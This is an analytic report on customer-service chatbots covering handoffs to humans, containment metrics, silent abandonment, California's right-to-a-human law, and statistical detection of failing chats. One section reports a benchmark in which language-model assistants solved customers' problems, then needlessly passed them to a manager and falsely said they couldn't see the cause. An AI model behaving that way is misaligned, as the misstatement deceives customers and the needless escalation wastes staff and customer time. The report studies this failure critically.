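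Across all 273 participants, the penalty lowered the transfer rate by an estimated 14.4 percentage points when transferring and continuing paid the same. Dislike of losses didn't fully explain this. The researchers think participants found the calculation hard and, as a mental shortcut, avoided whatever carried a penalty. Consistent with this, the gap was only two points when transferring paid about 25% more and the right choice was easier to see.

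In a second experiment, participants transferred more often when another customer was waiting, and on average they neither overreacted nor underreacted. Showing staff the queue may therefore be a safer way to influence transfers than fining them. The participants were not working call-centre agents, so the size of the effect may be different in a real firm.

Software doesn't share this dislike of penalties, but it acts on whatever penalties its designers set. A containment target effectively penalises the designers for every handoff, and they may overreact to it as the participants did.

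### Handoffs that should not happen

Many customers never need a person, as the Alibaba chats without a handoff suggest, but assistants sometimes hand them over anyway. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a situation where language models often make this mistake. They gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated customers, each played by another language model. In each of the 132 customer-service cases, the assistant has a written policy and tools for looking up records and carrying out decisions. Eight simulated customers each have a particular habit, such as asking several questions at once, and a neutral one has none. The main analysis covers 14 of the models.

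In 41 cases, the assistant should approve the customer's request and close the case. It passed 3.8% of these conversations to a manager with the neutral customer, and 31.2% (179 of 574) with a customer who kept asking why the problem had happened. Under the grading rules, 152 of those 179 were wrong endings. The assistant had already solved the problem, but it told the customer that it couldn't see the cause and offered a manager instead.

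In one of these cases, the company had removed a service by mistake. All 20 models had a record that gave the reason only as an error. Three told the customer it was an error and closed the case, while the other 17 restored the service correctly and then called in a manager.

If 1,000 customers with approved requests pressed for a reason, the difference between the two rates would result in 274 extra handoffs. At ten minutes each, they would take about 46 hours of staff time.

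These results are a problem for rules that count repetitions. A customer may ask the same thing three times because the assistant keeps failing, or because the problem is solved but a question about it remains unanswered. Before handing over, an assistant should check whether anything is left for a person to do.

Deng and colleagues also found the opposite error. In 34 cases, the policy required the assistant to refuse a request and then escalate it, which meant taking a callback number and notifying a manager. One simulated customer said "never mind" as soon as the assistant refused. Wrong endings rose from 0.7% with the neutral customer to 25.0% with this one, because the customer left before the assistant finished escalating. An assistant that asked for the callback number before announcing the refusal might lose fewer of these customers.

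"Wrong" here means contrary to the written policy, and a real customer might welcome a manager's explanation even when the policy doesn't provide for one. The simulated customers also aren't representative, so 31.2% is not an estimate of how often real assistants hand over needlessly. Still, the comparison shows that persistence can trigger a handoff even when the underlying problem stays the same.

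### Learning the rule from experience

The worked example assumes the company knows how often each attempt will succeed, but in practice it has to find out while serving customers. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a system with one human worker, a chatbot and several types of task. Using the chatbot on a task costs money, and the task joins a queue for the worker if the chatbot fails or isn't used. The chatbot's success rate and the worker's speed on each type of task are not known in advance.

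The policy uses the chatbot on a new task when r × p × Q is at least V. The penalty for leaving a task of this type unfinished is r, the chatbot's estimated chance of success is p, and the number of such tasks already waiting for the worker is Q. V sets how much weight the policy gives to the chatbot's cost. The worker serves the task type with the highest product of r, Q and estimated service speed.

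The policy deliberately makes its estimates optimistic by adding a margin to each one. The margin is large when there is little data and shrinks as results come in. This makes the policy more likely to try the chatbot on types of task it has rarely handled, so one unlucky failure doesn't rule it out.

Montanari and colleagues compare the policy's total cost with that of the best policy that knows all the probabilities from the start. For K types of task and T tasks, the extra cost grows no faster than K√(T log T), provided the system has some spare capacity, so the extra cost per task shrinks towards zero as T grows. In simulations with five invented types of task, the policy did better than always using the chatbot, never using it, or using the same rule without the optimistic margins.

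The policy is still some way from being a usable rule for contact centres. The total cost includes tasks left in the queue at the end, but not the time customers spend waiting before then. The theorem sets V = √T, which is 100 when T = 10,000. With that setting, for a task type from the simulations with r = 2.3 and p = 0.82, the policy would start using the chatbot only when about 53 such tasks were waiting.

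The policy also covers only whether to use the chatbot on a task, not when to stop mid-conversation. Learning when to stop is difficult because an assistant that always hands over after two failures produces no data on how often a third attempt would have worked. To get that data, the company would have to keep some customers with the assistant longer than it currently thinks best, and some of them would be worse off.

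### Handing over to another model

An assistant can also hand a problem to a stronger model before it involves a person. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 software-repair tasks, starting each with a cheaper model and switching partway through to a more capable one from the same company. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged over seven switching points.

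| Approach | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model only | 60.7% | $0.40 |
| Stronger model only | 79.2% | $0.72 |
| Switch and pass on the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 |
| Abandon the work at the switching point and restart with the stronger model | 79.2% | $0.90 |
| Let the cheaper model finish, then restart with the stronger model | 79.2% | $1.12 |

When the stronger model continued from the full history, later switches recovered less of the quality gap between the two models. With a pair of Claude models, early switches recovered 57% of the gap and later ones 39%. With a pair of OpenAI models, the figures were 44% and 30%. When Ganz and colleagues removed the history but kept the edited files, the average recovery rose from 47% to 64% for the Claude pair and from 36% to 84% for the OpenAI pair. The record of the cheaper model's mistakes seems to have made the stronger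 model perform worse.

With a restart, handing off late did almost no harm. For the Claude pair, waiting until the cheaper model had finished cost 22 cents more than restarting earlier and didn't lower the success rate.

The timing of the switch often made little difference in conversations either. Ganz and colleagues used 535 tasks in which a scripted user revealed one requirement per turn. On database questions, the pair of Claude models scored 67.3% whether the stronger model took over after the first turn or just before the last. On programming tasks, the score fell from 88% with the early switch to 80% with the late one. Late switches were cheaper because the stronger model handled fewer turns.

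These conditions are much easier than those in a service chat. The scripted user never became impatient or left, and a model can start again from the original task without making anyone repeat themselves, whereas customers must do so after a cold transfer.

Trying a stronger model before handing off to a person can still be useful. In the worked example, if trying one after two failures costs the same as another attempt, it is worthwhile when the model would solve more than a fifth of the remaining problems. The customer will still experience it as a third attempt, so if two failures have already made them angry, the stronger model has to solve a larger share to be worth trying.

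## What does abandonment reveal, and what does it hide?

The calculations in the previous section assume that the customer stays until the assistant has finished trying, but many customers leave first. Leaving is probably the most common sign of a failed chat, since it takes less effort than complaining. It is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose an assistant explains how to return a pair of shoes, and the customer writes nothing more. The chat log looks the same whether the customer is satisfied and printing the label, has left to catch a bus and will try again tonight, or has decided that the assistant is useless.

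### Customers who leave without saying so

When a caller gives up on a telephone queue, they hang up and the system registers it. In a text queue, people often stop looking at the window without closing it, so they keep their place and an agent eventually greets someone who isn't there. The most detailed study of this behaviour, called silent abandonment, is *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025). It used records from LivePerson, a supplier of contact-centre software, including about 332,000 conversations from May 2017 at a US telecommunications company. Only human agents answered these chats, so the study is about people who left a queue, not people who gave up on a chatbot.

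Silent leavers are hard to identify because the company let customers type while they waited. Suppose a customer asks about a bill, an agent replies 15 minutes later, and the customer never writes again. They may have left before the reply, or read it and got what they needed without saying thank you. Timestamps can't distinguish the two. Across 17 companies, these uncertain conversations made up 3% to 70% of the total, with an average of 22%. At the telecommunications company they made up 24.4%. Another 5.1% of customers closed the window while waiting, and the company counted only these as having left.

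To sort the uncertain group, the researchers read 650 of its conversations and judged that 308 of the customers had left before the agent arrived and 342 had received service. They then trained a classifier on features such as the length of the agent's messages, the time spent in the queue and certain words. In testing, it correctly identified 85% of the silent leavers and 76% of the other customers. It did better on a further 100 conversations, classifying 91 correctly. Over the whole month, it labelled 51.8% of the uncertain customers as silent leavers, equal to 12.6% of all customers. Total abandonment was therefore 17.7%, more than three times the company's own figure.

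The 12.6% may be slightly too high, because the classifier also flags some customers who did receive service. If a share p of the uncertain group really left, the classifier flags 0.85p + 0.24(1 − p) of the group. Setting this equal to 0.518 gives p = 0.46, close to the 47% that the researchers found by reading. Customers who left silently would then be 11% to 12% of all customers, still more than twice the share who closed the window.

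Some companies don't let customers type while they wait in the queue, so a customer who never answers the agent has clearly left. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the study, covers 33 of these companies. Customers who left silently made up 3% to 59% of their conversations and, on average, about two-thirds of all abandonment. At one transportation company they were only 27% of those who abandoned, so a company has to measure its own rate.

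### The cost of writing to nobody

The telecommunications company told its agents to contact an unresponsive customer at least twice more, at least ten minutes apart. On average, agents sent their last message to a silent leaver 20 minutes after being assigned the chat. The chat then stayed open for 114 minutes, largely because the system closed inactive chats only after two hours. Each agent could handle about four chats at once, and absent customers took up 15.3% of this capacity. Castellanos and colleagues multiply that share by a US chat agent's average pay of $35,664 and get a loss of $5,457 per agent per year.

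That is probably an overestimate. Agents sent only 3.2% of their messages to absent customers, or about $1,140 of pay. An idle slot costs the company money only if another customer is waiting for it, although at this company one often was. Much of the lost capacity also comes from the closing rule. If every chat had closed at its last message, absent customers would have taken up 5.9% of capacity instead of 15.3%.

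Companies can't know at the time which message in a chat will be the last. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) report in *Closing the Service* that companies close inactive chats after anything from 2 minutes to 2 hours. A short limit cuts off people who are still looking for their order number, while a long one keeps others waiting. The researchers simulated an alternative based on the timing of messages. In their model, each message makes another more likely, and this effect fades with time. If μ is the current expected rate of new messages and β is the rate at which the effect fades, the chance that the conversation is over is e^(−μ/β). A company willing to cut off 5% of conversations too early would close each one when μ/β falls to about 0.05.

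With a fixed threshold, the rule based on message rhythm did about as well as a fixed time limit. Both rules improved when the threshold depended on the queue, so that chats stayed open longer when nobody else was waiting, and the rhythm rule then did best. Such rules are meant for refund chats. They are not adequate for a crisis line, where silence may mean that someone is in danger.

For the queue itself, Castellanos and colleagues suggest three remedies:

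- A bot greets suspected leavers and brings in an agent only if the customer answers.
- The software counts a suspected leaver as half a customer when it works out how busy an agent is.
- Suspected leavers wait until a quiet period.

The researchers did not try any of these in a working contact centre. All three depend on spotting leavers before an agent picks up the chat, and the best classifier using only the information available by then was weak. Given one customer who had left and one who hadn't, it would rate the leaver as more likely to have left 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The greeting bot is the safest choice with a classifier this weak, because a customer wrongly taken for a leaver only has to answer a message. Under the third remedy, that customer would wait even longer.

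### How long would they have waited?

Staffing models such as Erlang-A require data on customers' patience, meaning the longest wait they would accept. Records show it only up to the point when someone gets service or leaves. If an agent answers after six minutes, we know only that the customer's patience was at least six minutes, which statisticians call a censored observation. Silent leavers are censored in the opposite direction, since their patience ran out at some unknown time before the agent arrived.

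In a hypothetical example, ten customers join a queue. Two close the window, one after 3 minutes and one after 5. Agents open each of the other eight chats after 6 minutes, but three of those customers have already left without closing the window.

| How the analyst treats the data | Calculation | Average patience |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the customers who closed the window | (3 + 5) / 2 | 4 minutes |
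| Counts silent leavers as served | (8 × 6 + 3 + 5) / 2 | 28 minutes |
| Assumes silent leavers left just as the agent arrived | (8 × 6 + 3 + 5) / 5 | 11.2 minutes |
| Assumes silent leavers left after 3 minutes on average | (5 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 3 + 5) / 5 | 9.4 minutes |

The last three rows divide the total waiting time by the number of people who left, which is correct if customers lose patience at a steady rate, as Erlang-A assumes. The first row ignores everyone who waited longer, so it makes customers look far too impatient. The second row misses three departures, so it makes customers look about three times as patient as they are. A manager who relied on the second row would expect too few people to leave when the queue grew.

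The real data showed the same pattern. When Castellanos and colleagues counted every uncertain customer at the telecommunications company as served, average patience was 166 or 188 minutes, depending on the formula. Counting them all as having left gave 28 or 13 minutes. The researchers' method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at average patience and uses it to calculate how likely each uncertain customer was to have left before the agent came. It then re-estimates patience with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. This gave an average patience of 81 minutes, compared with 82 minutes from the conversations the researchers had sorted by hand.

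Customers may have been willing to wait 81 minutes on average, because an automatic message told them to get on with their day while they waited. But that figure doesn't fit well with the 17.7% abandonment rate. Under the model's assumptions, the share of customers who leave is the average wait divided by the average wait plus average patience. With an average wait of 8.8 minutes, that share is 8.8 / (8.8 + 81) = 10%. Average patience of about 41 minutes would match the abandonment rate. Perhaps patience varies more than the model allows, with some people leaving almost at once and others checking back hours later.

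Customers who typed at least two words in the queue had an estimated 2.9 times the patience of those who typed less. Inviting people to describe their problem while they wait might therefore stop more of them from leaving. But patient people might just write more, so Castellanos and colleagues recommend a randomised test to find out.

### What a containment rate counts

A chatbot company faces the same uncertainty about customers who go quiet, and a containment rate settles it by counting them all as successes. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 chats, with these invented outcomes:

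| Outcome | Chats | Customers who write again within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a person | 300 | not counted here |
| Left with an answer | 420 | 25 |
| Left because something interrupted them | 80 | 35 |
| Gave up | 200 | 90 |

The containment rate is 70%, because 700 chats ended without a person getting involved. The resolution rate, the share of chats in which the assistant solved the problem, is only 42%. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes how PayPal's assistant offered to connect Amy Pollick to a person after hackers emptied her account. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer. This happened four times. If she had then closed the window, her chat would have been counted in the bottom row and raised the containment rate.

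Counting repeat contacts corrects part of the error. In the example, 150 of the 700 contained customers write again, which leaves 550 apparent successes, or 55%. That is closer to 42%, but it still includes 110 people who gave up for good and 45 who never came back after an interruption, and it excludes 25 who had their answer. The company wants to know the resolution rate, but measuring it takes more work because someone has to check whether the refund went out, read a sample of chats, or ask customers, most of whom won't reply.

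The danger is greater when managers set a target for containment. Suppose the company hides the button for reaching a person, and handoffs fall from 300 to 200. Of the 100 customers who now stay with the assistant, 20 get an answer and 80 give up. Containment, the company's headline figure, rises from 70% to 80%. But if staff solve 90% of the problems that reach them, the number of customers with a solution falls by 70, from 420 + 270 = 690 to 440 + 180 = 620.

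### The case for containment

Many people who leave without a word have their answer, but others do not, so a departure alone doesn't show whether the assistant succeeded. Of the 650 uncertain customers whose conversations Castellanos and colleagues read, 53% had received service. Wang and colleagues found that Taobao chats without a handoff led to no more retrials than human ones, which also suggests that many of those customers had their answer. Similarly, a caller who hangs up on an automated phone menu may have heard the account balance they wanted. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate by Carmeli, Mandelbaum and Caspi (2019), based on call length, that 17% of callers abandoned one such system.

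Containment is also easy to measure, and it sets an upper limit on the share of chats an assistant resolved on its own, since it can't have resolved more than it contained. If the containment rate is 30%, the assistant can't be resolving half of its chats. If the rate is 70%, the share it resolves could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

Knowing where people leave a conversation would help explain why they left. A customer who goes quiet after a refund confirmation is probably satisfied, while one who goes quiet after the third identical reply probably isn't. Companies have the logs to study this, but published field data on where customers drop out of service chatbots are scarce. The closest recent work, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), examines 67 real episodes in which general-purpose assistants gave shopping advice. In 49 of them, the user wrote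 nothing relevant after the advice. One user explicitly rejected the assistant's suggestions, and none reported buying anything or giving up. The study treats all 67 outcomes as unobserved. It does not claim that 73% of users dropped out or that 1.5% were dissatisfied, although the same records could be read either way.

### From complaints to a right to a person

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published *Chatbots in consumer finance* in June 2023, when all ten of the largest US commercial banks had chatbots. About 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The report describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One customer with a credit-card payment due that day couldn't get past the virtual assistant and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another received a notice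 for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have.

Complaints like these show how much a doom loop can harm customers, but not how common it is, because satisfied customers don't write to a regulator. The report also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% then needed a person. A vendor ran that survey, and both figures are hard to reconcile with the Taobao retrials.

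California has since gone furthest in turning such complaints into law. AB 578, in force since 1 January 2026, requires food-delivery platforms to provide a human representative when automation can't resolve a problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. A much broader law, AB 1609, followed on 28 September 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that bill, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), says "everybody hates" generative chatbots.

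The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person through an ordinary command or menu choice. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later violation, but customers can't sue under the law. The law exempts hospitals' healthcare communications and credit-reporting agencies, among others.

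An earlier draft set the limit at five minutes, which the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized as too rigid. The final version allows 15 minutes, and a business can offer everyone an appointment instead of ever connecting anyone within that time. Staffing is a real constraint, though. CX Foundation (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that such rules could raise demand for human agents by as much as 30%. In the earlier staffing example, 20% more work more than doubled the average wait.

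Elsewhere, the right to reach a person is narrower or still under discussion. A bill in the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, would require companies to disclose automation and transfer customers to a person on request (Contact Center Pipeline, 2026). In the European Union, consumers had no general right to a person when dealing with a company's chatbot as of June 2025 (LexisNexis, *EU consumer law and AI chatbots*, 2025), though a planned Digital Fairness Act might add one.

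The clock in AB 1609 starts when the customer asks for a person, so the law limits the response delay but not the detection delay. It doesn't protect a customer who gives up without asking. It could still improve the statistics, because companies that log these requests to show compliance could also stop counting a chat as contained when the customer asked for a person and never got one.

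## Why do automated detectors notice trouble so late?

A customer who doesn't ask for a person depends on a detector to notice trouble, and detectors often notice it several turns after it began. The delay has at least five causes, some much better supported by evidence than others. Researchers have rarely measured how many turns each cause adds.

### The signs come after the trouble

Users can't react to a mistake before they have read it, so a detector that reads only the user's messages starts at least one message behind. In the refund chat, the assistant gave the wrong answer in turn 3 and the customer first objected in turn 4. Clear signs of distress usually take longer to appear. For example, the emotional alarms that Wang and colleagues studied came later in a chat than the technical ones.

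*Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) compares how well a small language model spots offensive speech in a full transcript with how well it predicts that speech from the polite messages that came before. The model did substantially worse at prediction.

This is the best-supported of the five causes, because it is partly a matter of logic.

### Labels that mark the outburst

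A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the label usually describes how a conversation ended. It is easy to see that a customer swore in turn 7 or filed a complaint afterwards, but it takes much more work to establish that things went wrong in turn 3.

The problem is clearest in research on online arguments, where a model reads a discussion comment by comment and has to raise an alert before someone makes a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on discussions from a Reddit forum. The only label was whether moderators had removed the final comment for rudeness, and the models trained on everything before that comment. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) argues that this biases models towards tension that is about to turn into an attack. Models train only on conversations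 that are one comment from the end, but in use they have to judge a conversation after every comment.

Labels for every turn would help, but Tran and colleagues call them "difficult—if not impossible—to obtain" because people would have to judge at each moment where the conversation was heading. Experts also sometimes disagree about when risk emerges. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) had psychologists label simulated mental-health chats turn by turn. The psychologists usually chose the same turn, but when they disagreed, their choices were about two turns apart on average.

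Label lag is a plausible cause of delay, but nobody has shown how much delay it causes in service chats. The most accurate model in the comparison by Tran and colleagues raised its correct alerts an average of almost four comments before the attack, so late labels don't necessarily delay alerts until the last moment. Kim and colleagues also note that training on partial conversations has given worse results.

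### One message at a time

The detectors that use the least compute score each message separately. "Where is the rest of my refund?" is an ordinary question the first time a user asks it and a sign of failure the third time, but these detectors give it the same score each time.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested GPT-4o on their 555 customer conversations, giving it only the user's last message and then the whole conversation. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.67 to 0.86. With two worked examples in the instructions, the gain was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.84.

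More context doesn't help every detector. An older sentiment model's score fell from 0.65 to 0.34 when it received the whole conversation, partly because the assistant's apologies made calm chats look negative. There is good evidence that scoring single messages misses cases, but these tests graded whole conversations and didn't measure when the detectors raised an alarm.

### Thresholds that spare the staff

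Suppose a cue, such as a repeated request, appears in 10% of turns when a chat is going well and in 40% when it is failing. A simple detector counts the cues and raises an alarm when the count reaches a set number. The table shows the results for eight-turn chats that are either going well or failing throughout.

| Cues needed for an alarm | Healthy chats with a false alarm | Failing chats caught within eight turns | Average failing turns needed |
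|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 98% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 89% | 5 |
| 3 | 4% | 68% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 41% | 10 |

Each extra cue the detector requires delays the alarm by two and a half turns. A manager with few staff has good reason to choose the bottom row, but most failing chats would then end before the alarm goes off.

The arithmetic is certain, but there is little public evidence of companies setting live thresholds this way. Stamatis and colleagues report that the psychologists who checked Ash's conversations raised their threshold because they couldn't keep up, but those were stored chats, not live ones. Kim and colleagues cite a study of an alert tool for online discussions in which 62% of users named false alarms as a common problem. That is a reason to raise a threshold even when there are plenty of staff.

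Waiting can also be the right decision. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers play the forecasting task as a game. In the second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the discussions that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the best model, and were about as accurate overall, though they caught only 55.6% of the attacks. They held back when they expected the tension to pass, and were often right, rather than just waiting for more tension before acting. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alerts but only 24% of theirs.

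### Users who don't show it

Some dissatisfied users write nothing that shows it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer, and the task was to identify these messages. GPT-5.1, reading each message alone, had an average precision of about 26%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing.

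None of the methods scored much above 33%. One of the best looked for unusual messages, and its score rose from 20% to 33% when it could compare each message with the same user's previous one. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied to the answer with "SHORTER". The sample is small. Dissatisfaction with an answer is also milder than frustration, so some of these users may have had little feeling to show.

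In other cases the feeling is audible but missing from the words. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) examines calls in which an automated voice agent followed up with eye clinic patients. Human listeners judged that 39 one-word answers in 30 calls sounded frustrated. Five language models that read only the transcripts each found three or four of them. In one call, a patient said "No." calmly and, eighteen turns later, said it again with frustration.

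The researchers also looked for the first frustrated turn in each of six calls. Two models reading the transcripts caught it in only two calls, both times because the patient had stated the complaint. In another call, the models responded to the audio at once but to the transcript only seven turns later. Six calls are too few to estimate a rate. Audio alone doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 39 one-word answers from the sound when instructed to attend to delivery, but only 4 without that instruction.

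People in danger may not disclose it, even to clinicians. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites data on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. At the last contact, staff judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some may have hidden suicidal thoughts, while others may not have been suicidal that day.

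### Adding up the evidence

Counting cues works only in short chats, because the cue in the example would appear by chance an average of four times in a healthy chat of 40 turns. A better rule has to add evidence when the cue appears and subtract some when it doesn't.

This is the subject of quickest change detection, a branch of statistics about spotting a change in a stream of observations as soon as possible without too many false alarms. Its best-known rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each turn, the rule updates a score S:

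S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + ln(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>))

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the probability of what just happened if the chat is failing, and p<sub>0</sub> is its probability if the chat is healthy. The alarm goes off when the score S reaches a threshold h. The score can't fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch can't push it low enough to hide a later failure.

In the example, a turn with the cue adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 to the score, and a turn without it adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. If the first four turns are cue, no cue, cue, cue, the score after each turn is 1.39, 0.98, 2.37 and 3.75. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

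A healthy turn changes the score by 0.1 × 1.39 − 0.9 × 0.41 = −0.23 on average, so the score drifts back to zero. A failing turn changes it by 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 = +0.31 on average. This gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different failing turns look from healthy ones.

Suppose the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 healthy turns on average. A threshold of ln(1,000) = 6.9 guarantees this, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). At 0.31 nats per failing turn, the score takes about 6.9/0.31 = 22 turns to reach that threshold.

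That is longer than most service chats. The booking and reception exchanges in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' data averaged about 2.5 user messages, and the Taobao chats with emotional alarms had about 12 rounds. Five cues in a row would only just reach the threshold. In a chat with eight failing turns, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time.

The figure of 22 is somewhat too high, because a threshold of 6.9 allows far fewer false alarms than the company asked for. With the more exact approximations in the same paper, a threshold of about 4.8 is enough, which reduces the delay to roughly 15 turns. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, explains that no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM for the same rate of false alarms, provided the observations are independent and their probabilities are known.

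### Better cues and looser thresholds

The next table uses the simple formula, ln(1,000) divided by the evidence per turn, so all its delays are somewhat too long.

| What the detector can see | Nats per failing turn | Approximate delay in turns |
|---|---|---|
| One cue, in 10% of healthy and 20% of failing turns | 0.04 | 156 |
| One cue, 10% and 40% | 0.31 | 22 |
| Two independent cues, each 10% and 40% | 0.62 | 11 |
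| Three independent cues, each 10% and 40% | 0.93 | 7 |
| One cue, 5% and 60% | 1.14 | 6 |

Doubling the evidence halves the delay. Loosening the threshold shortens it much less, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm allowance. If the company accepted ten times as many false alarms, one per 100 healthy turns, the delay with the original cue would fall only from 22 turns to 15.

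These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- **Each turn is independent of the others, apart from whether the chat is failing.** Real turns depend on earlier ones, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A customer who has repeated a question once is likely to do it again, so the second repetition carries less new evidence. Cues also overlap. An angry customer may both repeat the question and ask for a manager, and two such cues give less than 0.62 nats. There are versions of CUSUM for dependent observations, but they need a model of the dependence.
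- **The change is sudden and lasts.** A chat that gets worse gradually gives less evidence at first, so the delay is longer.
- **The company knows how often the cue appears in healthy and failing turns.** Few companies have labels good enough to tell them.
- **The stream is long.** Service chats are short and the score can restart with each one, which leaves less time for false alarms to build up. The company can therefore use a lower threshold. This is why the simple count of four cues took only ten turns. With a cue this weak, though, the alarm still comes late in an eight-turn chat unless the company accepts many false alarms.

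The detector also needs a normal period to compare against. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM monitor for the quality of a model's own answers, which researchers tuned on one model and then ran unchanged on two others. It detected 6 of 18 declines in one and 1 of 18 in the other within 33 turns. Part of the problem was that the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. Quality also fell from the first turn, which left no normal period for comparison. A customer who arrives already angry after a failed phone call creates the same difficulty.

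### Rare crises

Crises are also a problem for detectors because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The figure leaves out people who only hint at such thoughts or never mention them, and it depends on OpenAI's own detection methods. The company calls it an initial estimate that could change materially.

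Suppose a detector flags 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Per 100,000 weekly users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of planning or intent | 150 | 135 |
| No such signs | 99,850 | 999 |

Of the 1,134 alarms, 135 are true, which is about 12%, so false alarms outnumber true ones by more than seven to one.

The result is much worse if the 1% error rate applies to each message. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>) of triggering at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of such users, the detector could wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000.

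Rarity also causes delay. Before any alarm, the odds are about 666 to 1 against a given user being in the group with explicit signs. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds in favour by 90 (90% divided by 1%), but they are still more than 7 to 1 against. Reaching even odds would take another 2 nats of evidence, or six or seven more turns if each turn supplied 0.31 nats.

Nobody should wait that long in a possible crisis if there is a low-risk way to respond. A detector that is right 12% of the time is good enough for asking the user a direct question or showing a crisis-line number, but not for sending the police to someone's home. A second check can also add evidence without waiting for another message. Areias and colleagues pass each flagged message to a slower model, which checks for harmless explanations such as a figure of speech or a past event.

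If software could rank alarms by severity, reviewers with too many could start with the most serious. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested commercial moderation tools on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. The tools separated high-risk from low-risk posts well (F1 of 0.86) but were poor at telling the four levels apart (macro-F1 of 0.395), and they put too many posts in the most severe level. Language models with clinically written instructions reached a macro-F1 of 0.562, which is better but still a weak basis for deciding whom to help first.

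### Don't language models read the whole conversation?

A large language model can escape some of these limits because it can consider all the earlier messages together instead of scoring each one alone. It can also recognise combinations of cues that nobody listed in advance. In the CUSUM example, it may get far more than 0.31 nats from a turn.

Areias and colleagues' system is the best evidence for this view. Its classifier reads all the earlier turns, and its first flag differed from the psychologists' by 1.9 turns on average, with a median of zero. It did no worse in longer chats. However, a language model wrote the patients' messages, which may have described their troubles more clearly than real people do. Areias and colleagues also work for Sword Health, the company that developed the system. The comparison starts from the turn at which psychologists could see the risk, so it leaves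 out any time before that.

The system also wrongly flagged 15% of the safe conversations. Those were mental-health chats, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. But if it wrongly flagged the same share of all safe users, and only 0.15% of users were at risk, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

A model with access to the whole conversation may not use it. Peart and colleagues gave six models the same five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either together in one message or spread over a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. Four of the models met the standards of experienced support workers in 26–59% of conversations when the cues came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the ranges were 68–97% and 59–87%, so the gap isn't inevitable. The test graded replies, so a model may have detected the cues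 without acting on them.

Every detector that sees only the past also has a minimum average delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this limit to the moment when a language model starts making things up. When false alarms have to be rare, the minimum is approximately the logarithm of the allowed interval between false alarms, divided by the evidence per observation. For Itkin's data, with one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), this gives 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, and they missed more than two-thirds of cases. The learned score captured less than a quarter of the evidence that Itkin estimates its inputs contain. Itkin attributes the shortfall more to those inputs than to the model's design and finds it close to irreducible with them, so a faster alarm would mainly need more informative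 inputs.

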